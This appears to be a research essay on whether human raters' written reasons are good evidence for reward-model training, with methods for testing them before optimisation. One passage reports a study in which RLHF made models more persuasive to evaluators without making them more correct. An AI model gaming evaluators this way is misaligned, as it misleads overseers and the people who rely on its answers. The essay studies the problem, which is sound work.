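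These results don't show whether raters can report their reasons accurately. The model that wrote the explanations had no access to the rater's thinking. It was given two texts and a label, and it produced a plausible account of why one might win, which is what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain themselves. Such accounts can still improve a reward model, probably because they direct training towards qualities that sensible readers care about. A developer who finds that human reasons improve a reward model therefore can't infer that those reasons were accurate reports.

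Rubrics derived from preferences work in a similar way. For *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model compared preferred and rejected responses and wrote criteria to tell them apart. A model then judged each pair using its criteria, and the researchers kept the criteria only if the verdict matched the human label. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a similar filter, applied after a model profiles each response and contrasts the two profiles.

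The filter removes criteria that point to the wrong response, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining ones describe what the raters wanted. If the preferred note is longer and has bullet points, then "prefer the structured note" and "prefer the fuller note" will both reproduce the label. A criterion that passes has met the same standard as a rationale that agrees with its choice. In real pairs the better text is usually better in several ways, so many criteria will pass.

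A bad rubric can be worse than no rubric. *C2* (2026) had two open models write rubrics for 300 pairs and used GPT-5 to grade them. Well-graded rubrics raised Qwen3's accuracy from 61.1 to 74.7 per cent, and poorly graded ones lowered it to 49.3. Tulu 3's accuracy rose from 50.3 to 58.5 per cent with well-graded rubrics and fell to 39.6 with poorly graded ones. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so well-graded rubrics would be expected to raise accuracy and poorly graded ones to lower it. The experiment does show that models follow the rubric they receive, so a reward model can be expected to follow rubrics built from misleading human reasons too.

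*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compared general rubrics that people wrote for research reports with rubrics that a model trained on human preferences generated for each request. The general rubrics predicted which report people preferred hardly better than chance, and the generated ones did substantially better. This is evidence against using one list of criteria for every request, but not against using raters' reasons. A rater writes about two particular texts, whereas the people who wrote the general rubrics had to guess in advance what would matter in every report.

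## Do crowd raters' reasons name the qualities that make text good?

A quality can help a reward model predict raters' choices and still be a poor one to train for. How often raters name such qualities depends on what they can notice and what they can check.

### What untrained raters notice

When a task has a right answer, researchers can check whether people's reasons point to anything useful. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to guess whether a person or a machine had written a text. Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes, some by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3. Workers who felt certain that a person had written a text explained why, and the others said what they would change to make it seem more human.

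Workers judging whether a person or a machine had written a text were right 57.9 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent with GPT-3, where chance would give 50. The researchers then labelled 150 explanations from the GPT-3 group. Of the labels, 47 per cent concerned the form of the text and 25 per cent its content. Forty-five explanations mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same cue. For example, some took a spelling mistake as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine.

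These reasons may have been honest. A rater who believes that machines can't spell will see a mistake, conclude that a machine wrote the text and say so. That reason accurately describes how the rater guessed, but spelling mistakes could not help raters identify machine text, because GPT-3 already wrote fluent prose.

The 47 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to preference rationales. A spelling mistake is a real fault even if it is no clue to the author, and people required to suggest a change often mention the easiest thing to fix. Clark and colleagues had also rejected workers whose explanations were vague or copied from the text, so the 150 explanations came from the more careful workers.

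They then tried to teach new workers which features to attend to. Some read a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. Others practised on examples with the answers explained, or compared human and machine versions of the same text. Seeing examples drew people's attention towards content, but no method raised accuracy above about 55 per cent. People can apparently learn to cite more sensible evidence without judging much more accurately.

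### What experts mention

Raters who pay attention to the content of a factual answer still need to know whether it is right. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, including biology, law and history. These experts compared pairs of answers to Reddit questions, some written by people and some by GPT-3, and justified each choice in a paragraph. The researchers coded 50 of these justifications, along with 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions using web pages.

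The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the experts' choice 12 times and the crowd workers' choice 6 times. The crowd workers were far more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which people can judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and equally common in each.

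The crowd workers and the experts also judged different questions. The crowd workers' justifications were optional and only about a third as long as the experts'. In Nvidia's data, every quality comes up less often in shorter reasons, so the difference between 36 and 20 could come partly from length.

The content of the experts' reasons is better evidence than the counts. An expert comparing two answers about blood clots pointed out that one wrongly described blood thinners as breaking clots down. A crowd worker with no medical knowledge could not have written that. The WebGPT workers could only check claims against the documents they had, which covered a limited part of each answer.

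Experts' reasons have limits too. One expert preferred an answer about baldness as more complete because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the other gave a single theory. The same expert noted that both answers left out genetics. "More complete" was accurate as a comparison, but a developer who read it as praise would train a model on an answer that omitted a major cause. The experts also disagreed with each other. In the fields with more than one expert, agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, where 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts valuing the same qualities differently.

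### Qualities that raters cannot check

Raters can sincerely write "B is more accurate" about an answer that only sounds certain, as the experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggested. Acting on that reason is therefore risky, even though accuracy is worth training for. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines what happens when training exploits this weakness. It trained models to answer questions and write programs using an ordinary, imperfect reward, and the answers became more convincing to human evaluators without becoming more correct.

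An invented example shows how training can make "accurate" a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Raters approve 80 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and write "accurate" each time. Training then makes the answers more persuasive, and raters approve 90 per cent of the correct ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

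| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 |
| Approved as "accurate" | 55 | 75 |
| Approved and correct | 40 | 45 |
| Share of "accurate" verdicts that are true | 73% | 60% |

A developer who counted reasons would find 20 more mentions of accuracy and might conclude that the training had worked. The raters are as sincere as before, and their mentions of accuracy still show that they care about it. But those mentions are now poor evidence that an answer is accurate, and they become worse evidence as the model gets better at persuading.

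The researchers also tried rewarding a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question task, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, and its unconvincing explanations led evaluators to mark that they were unsure. Raters could therefore give honest reasons for preferring a less accurate model. Their complaint about the explanations would still be fair, because a correct answer is of little use to a reader who can't tell whether to trust it.

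Developers can make some of these qualities checkable by giving raters the information they lack. *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark for long answers, used ten annotators who had studied relevant subjects and had reached 90 per cent consistency on a practice set. They were given a reference answer, picked out its key points and looked for them in each response. The researchers told them to concentrate on factuality and completeness, since nearly all the responses were already fluent. Someone else can check a reason such as "more complete" by counting the key points. But the count covers only points in the reference, so a response would probably get no credit for a good point that the reference lacked.

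### Trained and general readers of fiction

A short story has no reference answer, so researchers have to compare readers with each other. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to write excerpts in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

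Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. For some pairs, they chose the better-written excerpt. For others, they also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States. All of them had to justify each choice in writing.

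| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, ordinary chatbots | 27% | 57% |
| Closer in style, ordinary chatbots | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, GPT-4o trained on the author | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, GPT-4o trained on the author | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports that trained readers preferred human writing to that of ordinary chatbots by six- to eightfold. That figure compares the odds of choosing each excerpt, which exaggerates the difference. For writing quality, trained readers picked the human excerpt 73 per cent of the time, a little under three times as often as the AI one, while general readers leaned towards the AI excerpt. Trained readers also agreed with each other far more (0.41, against 0.08 for general readers), so one general reader's choice is a poor guide to another's.

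The trained readers gave detailed reasons. All three who compared a human imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte with GPT-4o's preferred the human one. Two objected to a simile that likened the passing weeks to a spaghetti noodle, and two to one that likened email subject lines to tarot cards. Readers who independently object to the same phrase are probably reacting to something in the text. But similes stand out, so a reader looking for evidence to support a choice would also be likely to pick them. One reader called the noodle uncooked, although the excerpt says it is overcooked.

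Three trained readers also compared the same human excerpt with one by the model trained on Tulathimutte's books, and this time all three preferred the AI version. Readers had praised the human excerpt as direct and restrained when the alternative was GPT-4o's ornate prose, but one reader called it "very distant and expository" next to the livelier imitation. Both descriptions could be true, because readers were judging the excerpt against different alternatives. A developer who trained a model for restraint because readers praised it in one set of pairs could therefore produce the flat prose that readers rejected in another.

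Expert readers also sometimes repeat the wording of the task or their training. The question about quality listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider, and one trained reader called the AI excerpt "more coherent and effective" and its ending "more fluent". Another faulted a chatbot's imitation of Junot Díaz for telling where the original shows, and "show, don't tell" is perhaps the best-known rule in creative-writing classes. These readers may have noticed real strengths or faults, but they already had words for them from the task or their training.

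Little is known about what the general readers cited, because the examples that Chakrabarty and colleagues print all come from trained readers. The researchers suggest that general readers "might focus on more surface-level features such as grammar, clarity or flow". They base this on the correlation between judgments of quality and judgments of style. Among trained readers, it fell from 0.64 with the ordinary chatbots to 0.39 with the specially trained models, but among general readers it only fell from 0.52 to 0.45. The same pattern could appear if general readers favoured whichever excerpt they enjoyed more, whether they were asked about quality or style. A count of what general readers mentioned would be much better evidence, since they made more than 9,000 judgments and had to explain each one.

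If general readers respond to grammar, the study may have favoured the AI excerpts. Before anyone judged the excerpts from the specially trained models, the researchers had GPT-4o correct their grammar, spelling and awkward phrasing. At least one human excerpt kept its misspellings.

### Trained students who disagree

Students with some training fall between these two groups, and they can disagree about fiction as much as general readers do. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers chose seven undergraduates in English and psychology from 70 applicants and trained them to judge stories on authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity and the power to provoke emotion. Each student compared 60 pairs of stories by language models. In every pair, one model had been trained to reason at length and the other had not. The students picked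 a winner on each quality and overall, and together left 112 optional comments.

Pairs of students agreed on the better story 51.9 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers argue that the students were carefully applying different standards. Six of the seven students made overall choices that matched their choices on at least one quality fairly well, and different students seemed to rely on different qualities. In their comments, some put narrative clarity ahead of emotional immediacy and others did the opposite. If the researchers are right, all the students' reasons could be true and there would still be no single quality to train for.

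The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A student who liked one story better may have marked it as the winner on most qualities, just as students who liked the warm teacher also liked his accent. The researchers take three pairs on which all seven students agreed as a sign that the students could recognise a clear difference. But seven people choosing at random would agree on about one pair in 60, so three is only slightly more than chance would produce. The students also could not mark a tie, though the stories in most pairs were probably close in quality.

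The students tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.59), although none of the five qualities refers to sentence length. The researchers also built an automatic judge from language models and tuned it to match earlier human ratings on the same qualities. Sharing a list of qualities evidently didn't make the judge and the students agree on which story had more of them, since the judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs and the students chose that story only 55.2 per cent of the time.

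Experts judging non-fiction don't necessarily agree either. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a pool of five experts read long research reports from three AI systems at a time and ranked them by their own preference. Their agreement was 55 per cent.

### Whose judgment to train for

Some people hold that ordinary readers are the right judges of text written for them. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that general readers are closer to the book-buying public than MFA graduates are. They also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI ones. On this view, a reader who enjoys the tarot simile isn't mistaken, and "it's more vivid" is a good reason to write more like that. The trained readers' dislike of it may reflect the taste of a small profession. In this study they were also comparing a machine's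 work with that of colleagues from similar programmes, whose style may have been familiar to them.

The opposing view is that experts find flaws that readers would mind if someone pointed them out. For factual text this is hard to dispute. Few people would still prefer the answer about blood clots after learning that it was wrong about blood thinners. For prose, the best evidence is indirect. Trained readers complained about clichés and the lack of a distinctive voice, and training a model on an author's books reduced the clichés and, in their view, supplied the voice. General readers then chose the AI excerpt 70 per cent of the time, up from 57 per cent, although their earlier choices had given developers no sign of a fault in the chatbots' prose.

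That rise has other possible causes. Training on an author's books changed much more than the clichés, the researchers corrected the new excerpts' grammar, and the two rounds did not cover the same set of authors. Cliché density also accounted for only about 16 per cent of the link between how recognisable an excerpt was as AI writing and how often trained readers rejected it.

A single comparison can also miss a fault that bothers readers more each time they see it. Someone who reads one 400-word excerpt sees an overwrought simile or two, but someone who uses a chatbot every day may see them in every story and come to dislike writing they would once have chosen. Trained readers may just have reached that point sooner, because they read a great deal of unpublished fiction. Nobody in these studies showed general readers the trained readers' objections and asked them to choose again. Even if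 many had changed their minds, it would be hard to tell whether they had noticed a flaw or an articulate critic had talked them into disliking the text.

The case for using expert raters is strongest when a text's purpose depends on facts its readers can't check, as with medical answers, legal explanations and computer code. If a crowd rater calls such a text "more accurate", someone who knows the subject needs to confirm it. Ordinary readers have the strongest claim to judge texts meant to produce a response in them, such as jokes, light fiction and letters of condolence. If most bereaved people find a letter comforting, it doesn't matter that a writing teacher objects to its clichés.

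Many texts need both expert and crowd judges. An expert can tell whether an explanation for beginners is accurate, but is poorly placed to judge whether a newcomer would follow it, because the expert already understands the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups in the study by Xu and colleagues, so a crowd worker's "easier to follow" may be better evidence than an expert's. Literary fiction is the hardest case, because a magazine for writers and a paperback for commuters have different readers, and a developer has to decide which readers the model is writing for.

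Sometimes the intended readers are the right judges but judge too early. Neighbours know what a note about building work should contain, but they may still prefer a cheerful one with bullet points and only notice that it has no phone number when the drilling starts.

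## How to test a stated reason before optimising for it

Suppose 30 per cent of several thousand written reasons praise the preferred text for being concise. Raters may have written this because they like short texts, because the guidelines penalised unnecessary length, or because the shorter texts were better in other ways. A developer can't tell from the reasons alone which explanation is right, so they should test these possibilities before training a model to write less.

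Some researchers skip this step. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model on choices and reasons together, assuming that a reason identifies the feature that caused the preference. Its reasons are about the behaviour of agents that carry out tasks, and people may be able to say quite accurately what they disliked about that behaviour, but the assumption needs checking when the reasons are about prose.

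### Lock the choice, then ask for the reason

Raters should choose first, and the website should lock their choice before asking for anything else. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), readers rated rewritten paragraphs this way and could not change earlier answers. HelpSteer3's raters instead wrote about each response before comparing the two.

Locking a rater's choice before asking for a reason doesn't help if raters choose with the explanation in mind, as research on reactivity suggests they may. So the developer also needs to randomly assign some raters to give no reasons, and others to work without reading the guidelines. Comparing the first group with the other raters shows whether asking for reasons changed the labels, and comparing the second shows how much of the praise for concision came from the guidelines.

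Making the reason optional reduces the pressure to invent one but produces few reasons. The students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* wrote 112 comments alongside 2,520 judgments, and people who volunteer a comment may not be typical. A developer could instead ask for a reason on a random tenth of the pairs, after locking the choice, so that raters don't know in advance which choices they will have to explain. A few swapped-choice trials, which present the rejected text as the rater's choice, would show how often raters defend a text they rejected, but not which of their other reasons are false.

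### Code the reasons without seeing the labels

"B is clearer" is hard to test because nobody can say in advance which text it should favour in a new pair. "A is too long" is easier to test because it implies that a shorter version of A would do better. Coders should therefore turn each reason into a concrete statement with a direction. Two coders working independently can record which quality the reason names, whether it counts for or against each text, and which words support that reading.

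The coders should not know which text won. A coder who knows the result is likely to read "B goes into a lot of detail" as praise if B won and as a complaint if B lost. In HelpSteer3, the opening sentence of each reason states the verdict, so it has to be removed along with the label.

Blind coding also shows whether the reasons agree with the labels. The coders read each reason, guess which text the rater chose, and compare their guesses with the record. Random guesses would be right half the time. If the coders are right 95 times in 100, the reasons and labels agree well, and the developer should report the other five cases instead of deleting them.

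A program can classify far more reasons than people can, but its errors affect the count. Chen and colleagues' rules for finding requests for shorter answers were right for 77 per cent of the comments they flagged, but found only about 22 per cent of all such requests. If rules with those error rates flagged 10 per cent of comments, the true share would be about 10 × 0.77 / 0.22, or 35 per cent. The 22 per cent figure has a range of 12 to 56 per cent, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 64 per cent.

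### Predict the rater's other choices

If raters know their own taste, those who praise concision should tend to choose shorter texts in other pairs too. To check this, the developer fits a model that predicts choices from text features alone, then adds each rater's coded reasons and sees whether the predictions improve. The reasons must come from different pairs than the choices they predict. Otherwise, a reason that only describes the winning text would look like a successful prediction.

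The developer should also test the model with each rater's reasons replaced by a stranger's. If the stranger's reasons help just as much, the reasons contain general information about what people like and nothing specific to the rater. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, shuffling the priorities that PRISM participants had stated beforehand between people 1,000 times. People's own priorities were not reliably better than the shuffled ones at predicting which text features they rewarded. Their requests for shorter or longer answers did better, predicting how much weight they gave to length in later conversations.

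Even perfect knowledge of a rater's taste would not predict every choice, because people change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. That repeat rate is consistent with different limits on prediction. Raters who pick their usual favourite in each pair 80 per cent of the time will repeat 68 per cent of their choices (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a perfect predictor would be right 80 per cent of the time. Raters who are certain about 36 per cent of pairs and guess on the rest will also repeat 68 per cent of their choices, but a perfect predictor would be right only 68 per cent of the time. The best possible accuracy on that task was therefore probably between 68 and 80 per cent, although 75 comparisons are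 too few to be sure.

The researchers found choices marked "slightly better" so inconsistent that they used only the "much better" ones to test models. A developer could do the same when testing reasons, but would then learn little about close calls.

A reason that passes this check describes a lasting preference, but the preference may have a different cause. A rater may reliably choose shorter texts because the better of the two models in this dataset happens to write less. Ruling that out requires changing the texts and seeing whether the rater's choices change.

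### Show new raters pairs that differ in one quality

To test whether raters value concision, the developer takes texts of the kind the model will write, makes a shorter or longer version of each that is otherwise the same, and shows the pairs to people who haven't taken part before. New raters won't feel they have to choose in line with a reason they gave earlier. The website shows the shorter text first to a random half of them, and doesn't give criteria, mention length or ask for a reason. If concision matters to them, they should choose the shorter text clearly more than half the time.

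Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came close to running this experiment. They had GPT-4o produce pairs of answers meant to differ only in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each quality, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The judges were recruited on Prolific, except that the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed expertise.

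People preferred the longer version in 33.7 per cent of the length pairs, which fits 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 24 to 44 per cent, so these readers favoured the shorter text. But reward models trained on people's choices preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time.

Longer answers usually win when nobody has edited them. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a public dataset of preferences, the longer response won 73 per cent of the comparisons in which it had at least one and a half times as many words as the other. This can be true even if people dislike padding, because an answer that is naturally longer often tells the reader more. Results for jargon also differ between unedited and edited answers. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of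 the time when the other had none, but people chose it in only 20.9 per cent of the edited pairs. The annotators and questions differed too, so editing may not explain the whole gap.

The preference for shorter text is less certain than the interval indicates. Every participant had to justify their choice, and the instructions warned that the researchers could not accept careless submissions. When two texts say much the same thing, "shorter" is the easiest reason to defend, and the study had no comparison group that chose without giving a reason. All three judges also agreed about length on only about 16 per cent of the pairs. The researchers reported 71.9 per cent agreement because they counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds.

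### When rewriting changes something else

Asking a language model to change one quality of a text usually changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, whatever it had been asked to change. If the developer compares an original text with a version the model shortened, readers may prefer the shorter one for its corrected spelling rather than its length.

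One way to test whether readers prefer shorter text is to have a language model rewrite the text twice. The model is asked to shorten the original, then to lengthen the shortened version, changing nothing else each time. It may still correct spelling mistakes, so readers compare only the two rewrites. Suppose that being shorter is worth s to readers and having no spelling mistakes is worth t. Comparing the original with the short version measures s + t, but comparing the two rewrites measures only s, because neither has mistakes.

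Reber and colleagues compared estimates from one rewrite and from two, using film reviews and a reward model. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the first letter affected the score, which should be close to zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, so beginning with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites showed no effect. Across the whole set, estimates from a single rewrite became less accurate as the researchers added mistakes, while those from two rewrites stayed near zero.

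Rewriting twice works if the side effects are the same in both directions, but for length they probably aren't. Shortening a text tends to remove facts, and lengthening it tends to add them. In an example of a length pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the shorter text is a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, a mention of the hormone cortisol and much heavier vocabulary. Anyone who preferred the plain sentence might have been rejecting the vocabulary rather than the length.

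The method also assumes that side effects add to the score without interacting with the quality under test. That assumption is doubtful for readers, who may forgive a spelling mistake in a friendly note but not in a legal one. Reber and colleagues measured reward models, so nobody has shown that the correction works as well for people.

A person therefore has to check the pairs. For length, the simplest check is to list the facts in each text and discard any pair whose lists differ. Someone should also check the instructions to the rewriting model. Bharadwaj and colleagues print the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing list formatting should be. This is probably a copying error in the paper, but the same mistake in an experiment would produce the wrong pairs.

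Two kinds of edit together can show what readers mean by "concise". *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models as judges, used some pairs in which the longer text was mostly filler and others in which the shorter text was a full answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. Human readers should respond to such pairs in different ways, depending on their taste:

| What the reader wants | Original or padded version? | Full answer or cut version? |
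|---|---|---|
| Fewer words, whatever they contain | Original | Cut |
| No filler | Original | Full |
| More words, whatever they contain | Padded | Full |
| Length makes no difference | Either | Full, if completeness matters |

A developer who showed only padded pairs would mistake a dislike of filler for a preference for short answers, and might train the model to leave the phone number out of the neighbours' note. Readers may also mean something other than word count by "concise". In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two annotators agreed on which of two mathematical proofs was more concise, although the proofs were 526 and 653 words long. It is therefore worth asking a separate group whether the shortened texts seem more concise.

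Broad qualities such as clarity are harder to isolate. Reber and colleagues point out that the instruction given to the rewriting model determines what the experiment measures. If the developer tells the model to make a text clearer by using shorter sentences, the experiment tests the effect of shorter sentences, which may not be what a rater meant by "clearer".

Adding a quality to texts that lack it can have a very different effect from removing it from texts that have it. A developer who wants to shorten a wordy model's answers should therefore run the test by cutting wordy answers rather than padding short ones.

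Raters who see two versions of the same text may also guess what the experiment is testing. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature may have made it more noticeable than it is in ordinary pairs. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing the edited pairs with ordinary ones or by showing each reader only one version of a text. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, four readers each rated 20 paragraphs and never saw both versions of the same one. Showing one version is closer to how people normally read, but it needs many more readers, because some rate more generously than others.

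### When the named quality competes with another

Readers can prefer a quality when everything else is equal but choose against it when something else influences them more. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of pairs. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again. The researchers left the excellent document unchanged but regenerated the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter before. The excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

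Yang and colleagues separate the influence of length, L, from that of everything else, Q, by assuming that the follow-up reversed only the effect of length:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives about 13 percentage points for L and 7 for Q. If the lawyers had written "better analysis" in the first round, about two-thirds of the advantage they were explaining would have been associated with length. But the longer documents may have contained more useful analysis, and regenerating the weaker ones may have changed their quality. Yang and colleagues therefore don't claim to have separated a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

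### How many pairs are enough

Suppose the developer whose raters praised concision in 30 per cent of their reasons now has 200 pairs that differ only in length, each judged by a different new rater. The shorter text wins 110 times, or 55 per cent. The 95 per cent interval around a share p from n independent judgments is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives about 48 to 62 per cent. Because 50 per cent is within that range, the result does not confirm the reason. If the shorter text had won 440 of 800 pairs, the share would still be 55 per cent, but the interval would be about 52 to 58, and the developer could conclude that concision has some influence.

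| Pairs | Shorter text wins | Share | 95% interval | Is the reason confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 110 | 55% | 48% to 62% | No |
| 800 | 440 | 55% | 52% to 58% | Yes, but the effect is small |

The smaller test doesn't refute the reason either. If readers really choose the shorter text 55 per cent of the time, a test with 200 pairs will miss the effect about seven times in ten. It takes about 780 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid a dollar per judgment. At that rate, 800 judgments would cost $800 plus the website's fees, which is very little compared with a labelling contract.

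The developer should also work out beforehand what result the 30 per cent figure implies. If 30 per cent of readers always chose the shorter text and the rest chose at random, the shorter text would win 0.30 + 0.70/2, or 65 per cent, of the time. Even the interval from 200 pairs excludes 65 per cent. A result of 55 per cent could mean that one reader in ten always chooses the shorter text and the rest choose at random, or that 30 per cent always want the shorter text, 20 per cent always want the longer one and the rest don't care. Concision hardly matters in the first population. In the second, half the readers care about length but disagree about which text they want, so one setting for everyone would be a mistake. Giving each reader several pairs would help to tell these populations apart.

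But several judgments from the same reader are not independent, so the interval must be wider. If each reader judged ten pairs, with a mild correlation of 0.1 between their judgments, the interval for 200 judgments would widen to about 45 to 65 per cent. Yang and colleagues allowed for such correlation by resampling lawyers, keeping each lawyer's judgments together. They estimated that wins dropped by about 27 points, with an interval of 11 to 41, compared with about 19 to 34 if every judgment were treated as independent. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* describes a statistical model that allows for differences between story pairs as well as between students, which matters when several people judge the same pair.

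### Train for the quality and ask other readers

Training can push a quality much further than in any pair of responses that raters saw. *BA-DPO* reports that a model's answers were 96 tokens (words or parts of words) longer after it was trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation. This method adjusts the writing model to favour the chosen responses without building a separate reward model. A model rewarded for concision could overshoot in the other direction and leave out what the reader needs.

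The last check is on the text that training produces. The developer trains two models in the same way, except that one also gets a reward for the tested quality, then asks people to compare their responses to the same requests. These people should resemble the eventual readers and should not have supplied the reasons or judged the edited pairs. Groups can differ in how consistently they judge. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers which excerpt was closer to an author's style, trained readers agreed with each other at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and general readers at 0.10, so a handful of general readers would give a developer very little evidence.

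A language model is cheaper than these readers but a poor substitute for them. Go and colleagues used Claude to simulate human judges when they compared their reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language model judges chose the more flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people were evenly split. If the judge shares the reward model's bias, the training will appear to have worked even if human readers see no improvement.

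If a text has a practical purpose, the developer should also test whether readers can use it. For a notice about noise, the developer could ask neighbours a day later whom to ring. The questions have to be hard enough that some people get them wrong. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions could not show whether either was easier to understand. The developer should also report results separately for different kinds of request, because shorter answers may help people who want a recipe but disappoint people who want a story.

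### What each kind of reason can support

Few developers can run every test on every reason, so it helps to know which kinds need the most checking. In the table, "shown" means that experiments support the claim or that anyone can verify it from the texts. "Inferred" means the claim is a reasonable conclusion that nobody has tested directly on reasons for preferring a piece of writing.

| Kind of reason | Does it describe the texts? | Did it cause the choice? | Is it worth training for? |
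|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable error: "B has no phone number" | Shown, by checking the text | Inferred: likely if the rater noticed it before choosing | Inferred: yes, if the error would matter to the reader |
| Concrete feature: "A is too long" | Shown, by measuring the text | Shown for length in edited pairs, for readers in general but not for any one rater | Inferred: only for some requests, and only up to a point |
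| Broad quality: "B is more informative" | Shown to match the rater's own impression, but only weakly related to measured features | Inferred: the impression may have decided the choice, but length or tone may have created it | Inferred: yes, if the model improves the quality itself and not just the impression of it |
| Overall impression: "B flows better" | Inferred: it may report a real feeling | Inferred: it may restate the preference | Inferred: too vague to train for directly |

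Developers can act soonest on checkable errors, because someone other than the rater can confirm them. They first need to break a broad quality into several concrete ones. "More informative" might mean more facts, more words or an answer to the question the user asked, and developers can make edited pairs for each and see which one readers reward. No edit would isolate an overall impression, so the choices of raters who didn't have to explain themselves are a better guide there than written reasons.
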